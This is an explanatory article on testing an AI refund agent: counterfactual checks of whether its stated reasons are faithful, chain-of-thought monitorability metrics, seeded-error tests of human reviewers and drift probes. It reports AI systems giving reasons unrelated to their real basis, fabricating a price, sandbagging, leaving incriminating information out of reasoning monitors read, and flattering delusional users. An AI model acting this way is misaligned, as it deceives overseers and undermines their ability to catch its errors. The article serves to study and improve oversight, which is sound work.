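The results are hard to apply to refunds. Emmons and colleagues scored only correct answers to difficult questions, because a model needs written steps to solve those. Many refund requests are easy, and on an easy question the reasoning may justify the answer without any connection to how the model found it. The researchers also scored raw reasoning, not the summaries that users see, so a shop that applies the scales to summaries partly measures the summariser. Training can make a model's reasoning less revealing, and the researchers advise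 developers not to use the two scores as a training goal.

### Changing one fact at a time

Faithfulness is the degree to which an agent's stated reasons are the ones that determined its decision. Nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to measure this directly. A counterfactual test is an indirect check that changes the fact the agent cited and sees whether the decision changes too. For example, if the agent refused a return because it was late, it should accept the same return when it is on time.

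Suppose the shop collects 200 refusals in which the agent cited the missed deadline. It replays each one in a sandbox with the same model, instructions and copy of the memory, but moves the purchase date so that the return falls on day 20 instead of day 48. The agent now approves 150 of the 200, so the cited reason was decisive in 75 per cent of the refusals, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

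The shop has to change the date everywhere it appears. If the order record now shows 20 days but the customer's message still apologises for being weeks late, the agent may refuse because the file is inconsistent.

Some of the 150 decisions could have flipped by chance, so the shop also replays all 200 cases unchanged. Suppose 12 of them turn into approvals. The agent then refuses 94 per cent of the cases with the real dates and 25 per cent with the new ones, so changing the date lowers the refusal rate by 69 percentage points rather than 75. To judge one customer's case, the shop needs to run each version several times. Nine refusals out of ten with the real date and one out of ten with the new date would be good evidence that the date decided the case.

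Another control is a change that should make no difference, such as moving the return from day 48 to day 52. If this flips more decisions than the unchanged replays did, the agent is reacting to something other than the 30-day rule.

The 50 refusals that stayed refusals are not necessarily cases of false reasons. Suppose that in 30 of them the customer had also broken the lamp, which is enough for a refusal by itself. The shop can separate the two reasons with three replays:

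| What the shop changes | Decision if each reason is enough alone | Decision if only the damage matters |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Refuse | Refuse |
| The damage | Refuse | Approve |
| Both | Approve | Approve |

If all 30 cases follow the middle column, the deadline was a true reason in each, though not a decisive one. The shop can then report that the deadline was decisive in 75 per cent of the refusals and sufficient alongside another reason in 15 per cent, with the remaining 10 per cent (20 cases) unexplained. Among the 170 cases without a second sufficient reason, the deadline was decisive in 88 per cent.

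Next, the shop keeps the real dates but changes something the agent never mentioned, reducing the customer's earlier refunds from five to zero. If 14 of the 20 unexplained refusals become approvals, the agent was relying on the refund history while citing the deadline.

The shop should try this change on the other cases too. Suppose it also turns 60 of the 150 refusals in which the date was decisive into refunds. The agent would then be enforcing the deadline against customers with many earlier refunds and overlooking it for others. The first test correctly counted those 60 explanations as true, but they don't mention that a customer with the same dates and fewer earlier refunds would have got a refund.

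The shop can't test every fact in the file. It can begin with the records the agent opened, which are listed in the action log, and with anything the agent must not use, such as the customer's name. If the shop tests 20 facts that have no effect, about one will appear to matter at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so it should repeat any surprising result on new cases.

A cited reason can fail this test without any sign of a problem in the text. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and its reasoning treated location as a key feature. When the researchers altered the text to make the inference more plausible, the model gave the same answer, so location did not seem to have mattered much.

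*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planting anything in the questions. One sign of it is a model giving the same answer to two questions whose answers should differ, with a different justification each time. The shop could ask the agent whether claim A is stronger than claim B, and then whether B is stronger than A. If the agent answers yes to both, it has probably fitted at least one of its arguments to the answer.

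*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside. This limits what the shop can claim, because an agent could pass all the tests above through a process unlike the one it describes. Consistency is most of what matters to a shop that wants to know which change would have led to a refund, but it matters less to a developer who wants to know what the model would do in an untested situation.

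### Hint experiments

Researchers have used planted hints to test faithfulness since at least 2023. They add a hint to a question, such as a user's opinion about the answer, and when the model changes its answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In the shop, the hint could be a line in the customer's message claiming that a colleague has already approved the refund. If the agent pays because of that line but writes only about the broken lamp, its reasoning is unfaithful.

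Another early method edits the reasoning instead of the question. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) inserted mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrased it, then recorded whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the edited passage. Models' answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others, and larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks. A company that uses a hosted Claude model can't run this test, because Anthropic requires operators to pass reasoning blocks back unchanged and the server reconstructs the original text from an encrypted copy.

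Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used multiple-choice questions with hints to test three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. All three were much more reliable than the non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o, at describing the hints that had influenced them. The researchers caution that the tasks were artificial and covered only one aspect of faithfulness.

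Anthropic published its own hint experiments in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes how, in these experiments, Chen and colleagues altered inputs and examined whether the written reasoning reflected the decision rule those inputs implied.

Whether a model mentions a hint can depend on the kind of hint. According to the review of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. If the refund agent behaved similarly, a shop that planted only misleading notes would conclude that the agent mentions nearly everything that influences it, even though it might hardly ever mention a note that led it to the right decision.

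### From faithfulness to monitorability

OpenAI has moved away from faithfulness as a goal. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that faithfulness is too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure. They instead measure monitorability, which is whether a monitor, usually another language model, can predict something about an agent's behaviour from its reasoning. An agent that multiplies large numbers may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, so its reasoning is not completely faithful, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow the calculation. Faithful reasoning can also be impossible to monitor if the monitor can't interpret it.

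The company's test suite, which dates from 2025, contains three types of test:

- Intervention tests change the agent's input, for instance by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask which steps the agent took.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the agent's behaviour had a property that the researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a programming task.

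The monitor can miss what it should flag and flag what it shouldn't, so OpenAI multiplies its sensitivity by its specificity to get a score called g-mean² (the square of their geometric mean). A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 scores 0.72. One that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0.

Intervention tests need an extra step, because the agent would sometimes have given the same answer without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let p₀ be the share of runs with a given result before the change, and p₁ the share after it. At least (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ of the later results are then due to the change, and

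monitorability score = share of those results that the monitor attributes to the change / [(p₁ − p₀) / p₁]

with a maximum of 1. Suppose the refund agent runs one borderline claim 30 times and approves it 12 times. The shop adds the line about a colleague's approval, and the agent now approves 21 times out of 30. At least 9 of the 21 approvals are due to the added line. If the monitor reads the 21 traces and attributes 6 approvals to the line, the score is (6/21) / (9/21) = 0.67. The formula doesn't show whether those were the right six, and a monitor that blamed the line for every approval would score 1. OpenAI's measure therefore includes specificity as well.

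Guan and colleagues also used 30 runs per version, which leaves a good deal of noise. Even if a change has no effect, about half of the estimates will be above zero. The team's first method kept all of these, so the monitor was sometimes expected to find an influence that didn't exist. The revised method splits the runs at random, using 60 per cent to decide whether there is a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. If the same runs were used for both, a chance result could lead to a case being selected and also inflate its score. An effect counts as real only if the estimate exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. In the refund example, 60 per cent of the runs is 18 per version, and the 30-point rise would fall just short of the threshold, at about 1.9 standard errors. The revised method therefore gives less noisy results but leaves out weak influences.

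The correction changed one of OpenAI's findings. On a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), one model's monitorability had seemed to fall during training because the model had largely stopped sandbagging and the original method marked the monitor down for not detecting any. Under the new method, too few valid cases remained after about 600 training steps to report a score.

### Results for current models

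*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied OpenAI's released tests to an experimental version of Google's Gemma model. DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model, even though it wrote less reasoning, which usually makes a model harder to monitor. The comparison is incomplete because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only outcome-property test available, so the monitor had no misbehavior to detect.

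In September 2026 OpenAI reported a decline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announced that the model's monitorability had decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information. The company added that its findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a decline under ordinary conditions as well:

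| What the monitor could read | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Less monitorable at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and final answers only | More monitorable |
| Reasoning and actions | Less monitorable at most output lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote almost nothing or left out the evidence the monitor needed. In three test environments, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer passages of equal length. At the medium effort setting, where Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, Astra scored lower in almost every environment. Comparisons therefore have to account for length, and a provider can change monitorability by changing the reasoning setting, without replacing the model.

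Astra also needs less written reasoning. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, it could do far more than earlier models. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of the tasks it can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

On a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the researchers' change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning, even when long, gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. Astra's final answers to these questions cited the change more often than those of its predecessor, Sol. An operator who can't see the reasoning may therefore learn more from Astra's answers than from Sol's, at least on questions like these.

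OpenAI reviewed some of the differences by hand and found that they did not reflect the models' openness. On one test, Sol scored lower because the monitor had misunderstood two long traces. Sol also served as the monitor, which may have made its own style of reasoning easier to follow. OpenAI published the overall scores only as charts. Its documentation now recommends a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose results could differ.

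A model can be less monitorable without behaving worse. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules, although OpenAI had to rely on monitoring for part of that evidence.

### How far to trust the reasoning text

Supporters of reading the reasoning can point to OpenAI's tests, in which monitors that could read it did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and answers. OpenAI already uses the reasoning to catch cheating by its models. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that a chain of thought can be useful evidence even if it does not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote after Astra's release that monitoring the reasoning "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

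Critics doubt that an agent's stated reasons can validate its decisions. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* cites Barez and colleagues, who consider such text imprecise, fragile and misleading because nothing guarantees that it matches the process behind the decision. A fluent but false explanation may be worse than no explanation if it leads staff to stop checking.

The two sides mostly have different uses in mind for the stated reasons, either finding problems or ruling them out. Suppose the refund agent improperly relies on refund history in 100 of 1,000 refusals and mentions it in 40 of them. The shop can quickly find those 40 by searching the reasoning, and each mention is strong evidence of a problem. The lack of a mention is only weak evidence that there is no problem, because 60 of the other 960 refusals also relied on refund history. That is about 6 per cent,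 compared with 10 per cent of all refusals.

The share of problems that the agent reports can also change. If the provider moves the shop to a model that writes less, mentions of refund history might fall from 40 to 10 while the agent still relies on it in 100 cases. Anyone counting mentions would think the problem had shrunk by three quarters. The counterfactual tests don't depend on what the agent writes about refund history, and the shop can run them without access to the raw reasoning. The shop should repeat them whenever the model or its reasoning setting changes.

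## Testing whether people can predict and correct the agent

The refund agent's reasons can be true and easy to read but of little use to staff. Suppose it writes 900 accurate words about every disputed claim, with the deciding fact somewhere in the middle. A staff member with two minutes per case will probably miss it. Or suppose it truthfully cites a fraud score of 0.71 against a limit of 0.70. Staff who don't know what raises the score can't predict the next refusal.

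Decision clarity is by definition about a person who reads the record. The counterfactual tests compare the agent's reasons with its behaviour without involving a reader, so the shop also has to test its staff. It can ask them to forecast the agent's decisions, catch mistakes planted in their queue, and trace a bad outcome to its cause.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues in which 74 per cent of deployed systems relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, yet people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's to reach the same reliability.

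### Forecasting the agent's decisions

In a prediction test, staff study past traces, then predict what the agent will decide in new cases. This measures what researchers call simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one case with its decision and explanation, then predicts what the model would do if the case were slightly different.

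For a forward test, the shop could give everyone the same 20 past claims, showing one group the agent's decisions and explanations and the other only the decisions. Both groups then predict the agent's decisions on 20 new claims, without seeing its explanations, which would reveal the answers. The shop must ask them what the agent will do, not what it should do. It should choose ten new claims that the agent approves and ten that it refuses. Otherwise, if the agent approves 62 per cent of requests, someone who always answers "approve" will be right 62 per cent of the time.

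Suppose the group without explanations is right 66 per cent of the time and the group with them 75 per cent. By the formula used for the memory test, detecting this difference takes about 400 forecasts per group, or 20 people with 20 claims each. The number needed is somewhat higher because one person's forecasts tend to go wrong in the same way. A small company can have each person forecast some claims with explanations and others without, but people who see explanations first may remember them when they forecast the others.

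The counterfactual version takes less work to prepare because the shop already has the answers from its sandbox replays. The shop shows staff a refused return from day 48 and asks what the agent would have done on day 20, or if the customer had had no earlier refunds.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a counterfactual test with 28 volunteers. They saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may well be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase could come from looking at the question a second time.

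Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the altered question. Others were persuasive but irrelevant to that question. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to wrongly conclude that the model would call police work dangerous. The refund agent's "48 days, and the limit is 30" gives staff a rule they can apply to the next claim, unlike "after considering all the circumstances."

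The explanations would have looked far more useful if language models had replaced the volunteers. On a larger set of questions, explanations raised the accuracy of Hong and Roth's stronger AI judge by about 15 points and the weaker one's by about 31. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60 per cent of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models used in this way can make their predictions without using the explanation.

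### Catching planted mistakes

In a seeded-error test, the shop mixes decisions it knows to be wrong into the ordinary review queue. Staff know that some cases are planted but not which ones, and the software blocks payment on those cases whatever the reviewer decides. Mistakes from past audits make the best seeds because invented ones may be easier to spot. The shop should plant only a few, because a reviewer who finds an error in every fifth case will look harder than usual.

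The shop records two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that they reject. Signal detection theory combines these into a measure of how well someone tells wrong decisions from sound ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The theory assumes that each decision looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree, and that the reviewer rejects those above some threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound decisions and another, with a higher average, for wrong ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0.

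Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors and reject 10 per cent of sound decisions. Then d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. Another team catches 80 of the 100 errors but rejects 25 per cent of sound decisions. Its d′ is 0.84 − (−0.67), also about 1.5. The second team tells errors from sound decisions about as well as the first, but it is more suspicious, so it catches 20 more errors and rejects 15 more of every 100 sound decisions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI overseers, notes that a single accuracy score can't distinguish sharper judgment from greater suspicion. The shop can change how suspicious its staff are by changing their instructions, but to raise d′ it probably has to give them better evidence or more time.

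The formula fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard correction that replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases. A reviewer who rejects none of 50 sound decisions therefore gets a false-alarm rate of 0.01. Samples also need to be fairly large. With 100 seeded errors and 400 sound decisions, a d′ of 1.5 has a margin of error of about 0.3.

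Many operators record only how often staff approve the agent's decisions. If e is the share of decisions that are wrong,

approval rate = 1 − [e × hit rate + (1 − e) × false-alarm rate]

One approval rate can't determine three unknowns. In each row of this table, reviewers approve 970 of 1,000 decisions, or 97 per cent.

| Situation | Wrong decisions | Wrong ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Wrong ones approved | d′ |
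|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, attentive reviewers | 20 | 18 | 12 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Poor agent, inattentive reviewers | 150 | 20 | 10 | 130 | 1.2 |
| Poor agent, reviewers rejecting at random | 200 | 6 | 24 | 194 | 0 |

A random audit gives the shop the share of wrong decisions, and a seeded-error test gives it the other two rates.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues planted errors in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with the agent's help. In two of the six, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 such defects for which the researchers had a result. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

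In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the compulsory check of the code, but in only 40 did they examine a risk specific to the task. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases and recognised it in 30. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

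The detection rate ranged from 8 per cent for one task to 75 per cent for another, so the shop has to use a similar mix of seeded errors each time it repeats the test. Timing may also matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Even so, the shop should hold back feedback on seeded errors until the end of the test, because feedback on one error may make participants more alert to the next. The feedback is still worth giving, because the share of defects participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent after they saw their results for the first three tasks, although practice may explain part of this rise.

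### Tracing a bad outcome to its cause

A reconstruction test measures whether a reviewer can find the source of a known wrong decision. The reviewer gets the trace and identifies where the error entered, and the team records the answer and the time taken. To know the correct answer in advance, the team can cause the error itself. In a sandbox, it adds a false lesson to the agent's memory and keeps the cases that the agent gets wrong with the lesson but right without it.

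Suppose reviewers get 20 minutes for each of 40 traces and find the cause in 26, so they solve 65 per cent within the limit. The average time for solved cases would be misleading by itself, because it falls when reviewers give up on the hard ones.

The task becomes difficult when traces are long. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students in computer science looked for the earliest decisive error in failed agent runs, which averaged 156 steps. They knew that each run had failed and could read an AI-written summary of its activity. Two students examining the same run named the same step in only 40.3 per cent of 310 comparisons, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 per cent. If each run has one correct answer, at most one student in a disagreeing pair can be right, so the students' average accuracy in these comparisons was at most 40.3 +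 59.7/2, or about 70 per cent.

Errors are hard to trace partly because later work hides them. In one run, an agent planning a trip treated nightly prices as the price of a two-night stay. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget but left the lodging total unchanged. Half the runs continued for at least 48 steps after the decisive error.

Errors seem to be easier to find in shorter traces. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in each run. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.91 on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and 0.674 on longer runs with more code. The refund agent's traces are more like those from the customer-service tasks.

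For real incidents, where nobody planted the cause, the shop can test a reviewer's answer by correcting the step they named and letting the agent continue from there. *TrajAudit* (2026) did this for 30 failed programming runs, and the agent succeeded in all of them. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove the step was the only cause. The shop should also resume the same runs without the correction, since an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt by luck.

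### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

Experiments on people who make decisions with an AI's advice usually measure two kinds of mistake, over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the person accepts (1 minus the hit rate) and under-reliance as the share of its correct decisions that the person overrules (the false-alarm rate). Automation bias is the related tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for other evidence.

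An explanation can reduce under-reliance just by making people agree more. Suppose that without explanations the shop's reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong decisions and reject 10 per cent of sound ones. With explanations, they catch 46 per cent and reject 5 per cent. Discernment (d′) is about 1.5 in both cases, so the explanations have only made the reviewers more trusting. If a tenth of the agent's decisions are wrong, the share of cases that reviewers handle correctly still rises from 87 to 90 per cent, because sound decisions far outnumber wrong ones. If three tenths are wrong, it falls from 81 to 80 per cent. Joint accuracy, the only outcome measured in some experiments, can therefore improve while more wrong decisions get through. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends separating discernment from the threshold for this reason.

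In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people worked on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Language models write more fluent explanations than the systems of 2020 did, but the results have often been similar. In *From Text to Trust*, participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. An analysis written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance on either task. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that explanations did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and that they increased reliance on wrong predictions at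 least as much as on right ones.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite using questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Explanations from a language model raised people's accuracy to 72.5 per cent, from 48.5 per cent when they saw only the AI's answer. People agreed with the AI more often when it was right (89.2 per cent, up from 62.5) and also reached the correct answer more often when it was wrong (47.5 per cent, up from 27.5). These rates imply that the AI alone was right on 60 per cent of the questions, so people did better than the AI when they saw explanations and worse when they didn't.

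The difference may be due to the kind of task. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, but nobody can verify a forecast of reoffending by reading the reasons for it. If that explains the difference, the refund agent's explanations should help most when staff can check them against the file, as with a missed deadline, and least when they concern a customer's honesty.

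Few of these experiments involved agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary trace, and 10 of 12 completed attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent made up a youth price when it couldn't find one, and only three participants noticed.

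The second study compared summaries of finished traces. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. Several participants defended wrong answers by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

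In the third study, the researchers compared the plain trace with an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Accuracy was 77.1 per cent with the new interface and 72.9 per cent with the plain trace. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either one. The whole improvement came from two correct answers that they had rejected when using the plain trace. When they found an error, they took 230 seconds with the new interface instead of 271. But when they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the plain trace. The study had 12 participants, too few to rule out a moderate improvement in error detection.

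### How supervision changes with experience

Most work on human oversight is either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead draws on real use of Claude Code. Users with 750 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in over 40 per cent of sessions, about twice the rate of new users. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

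Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve every action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have come to trust the agent, and their extra interruptions show that they are still watching it.

The figures fit other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings push new users towards approving each step. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Not every interruption corrects a mistake. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

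Later evidence from the same company supports the less favourable reading, that attention declines. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The blog Hyrax reported that in a test with dangerous commands, people stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent, a rate Hightower (2026) also gives. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which reportedly stopped 89 per cent of the commands. Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour but points out that the classifier still misses 11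 per cent.

A falling hit rate can mean that people have become worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, which d′ measures, or only that they have become readier to approve both. If they refused 3 per cent of harmless commands throughout the session, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. If those refusals dropped from 3 to 0.5 per cent, d′ stayed at about 0.9 and only their readiness to approve changed. More dangerous commands get through in both cases, but the remedies differ. Hyrax reported that users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they may read a plan more carefully than the fiftieth prompt.

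Repeating a seeded-error test over time can show whether reviewers approve more of the agent's decisions because it has improved or because they are paying less attention. The shop plants the same mix of errors for each reviewer in the first month and the sixth, at random points in the shift, and audits a random sample of the agent's decisions in both months. If the agent has improved, the audit will show fewer wrong decisions and reviewers will still catch about 60 of 100 seeded errors. If reviewers are paying less attention, they will catch fewer. For staff who let the agent act without approval, the shop can plant an error in a sandboxed session and record whether they interrupt the agent before the payment goes out.

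An agent can improve while its reviewers get worse at catching its errors. Suppose the error rate of a shop's agent falls from 10 to 4 per cent, while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60 to 30 per cent. The number of wrong decisions that reach customers drops from 40 to 28 per 1,000, so the shop has no obvious reason to worry. But if a later update returns the agent to its old error rate and reviewers still catch only 30 per cent of errors, 70 per 1,000 will reach customers.

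## Detecting change with a fixed set of test questions

If staff have stopped looking closely at the refund agent's decisions, an update that doubles its error rate can go unnoticed for weeks. The shop can look for such changes by repeatedly giving the agent a fixed set of test cases, which researchers call a probe set. Because the cases never change, a shift in customers' requests can't explain a change in the answers.

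The method has five steps:

1. The shop chooses, say, 180 refund requests and writes down the correct decision for each. It freezes everything the agent will see, including the customer's message, the order record and the date.
2. At release, it runs the agent on all 180 requests several times and stores the traces as a baseline, along with the model version and settings. One run is not enough, because a lucky score on release day would make every later run look like a decline.
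3. It repeats the run on a schedule, such as every Monday, and after every known update.
4. It compares each answer with the baseline answer to the same question.
5. It reports the change, the margin of error and the smallest change that the test could have detected.

The shop should compare each run with the original baseline as well as with the previous run. An agent that loses one point a month never shows a noticeable drop from one month to the next, but after a year it is 12 points worse.

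A probe run must not write to the agent's memory. If the agent stores lessons from the probes, it will do better on them next time without doing better on anything else. The shop should therefore run a copy of the agent in a sandbox, with a read-only copy of its current memory. It should also delete the transcripts afterwards, because in Jung and colleagues' simulations one model searched transcripts of earlier sessions even when its memory was switched off.

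### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and widely discussed study of this kind, compares how the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
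| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counts "happy numbers" (a digit puzzle) correctly | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Writes code that passes the tests as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Writes code that passes once extra text is removed | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study had confused capability (what a model can do) with behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers' first analysis counted the code as a failure for that reason alone. The last row of the table, which the researchers added later, supports the objection because it shows that GPT-4's code had improved.

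The essay also pointed out that the original prime test contained only primes. It found that on composite numbers the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "composite", so neither could do the task. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test, and the March version still scored 84 per cent. The results may differ because the essay used only composites with no factor below 30, while the researchers drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The June version did call nearly everything composite, recognising only about 2 per cent of the primes. The shop's probe set also needs both valid and invalid claims.

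A change of format can still break an agent, because the software around the model has to read its output. The researchers also tested an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. With GPT-4, the agent's share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2 per cent in March to 37.8 per cent in June. In one March example, the model had found the answer but wrote it in a form the agent's software couldn't read. The shop should therefore score both the model's decision and what the agent did with it, since a formatting fault is usually much easier to fix than a loss of ability.

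Average scores can hide many changes in individual answers. GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent between two versions, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. The newer version corrected some mistakes and made new ones.

Some answers change even if the model doesn't. A null test measures how often this happens by comparing two samples from the same unchanged system. GPT-3.5 answered 27 per cent of a set of opinion questions differently in June than in March. When each version was run twice, the March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8 per cent of the questions and the June version's on 7.0 per cent, so most of the 27 per cent was a real difference.

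*ChatLog* (2023) ran the same benchmarks on ChatGPT every month. ChatGPT's score on a reading test dropped from 58.1 to 48.2 per cent between March and April. Across the benchmarks, scores shifted notably twice and changed little in between. Sudden shifts like these suggest a new version of the model.

### Models that change behind the same name

Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side, so an operator that kept using the March version would have avoided the June version's problems. But some model names carry no date, and the provider can switch them to a new version at any time. *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Eight of the nine providers it examined publish release notes, but only two flag changes that affect safety.

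Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested the model behind one such name, "gpt-5-chat-latest". A language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Graders counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. Harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August 2025, but in October, under the same name, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar factor.

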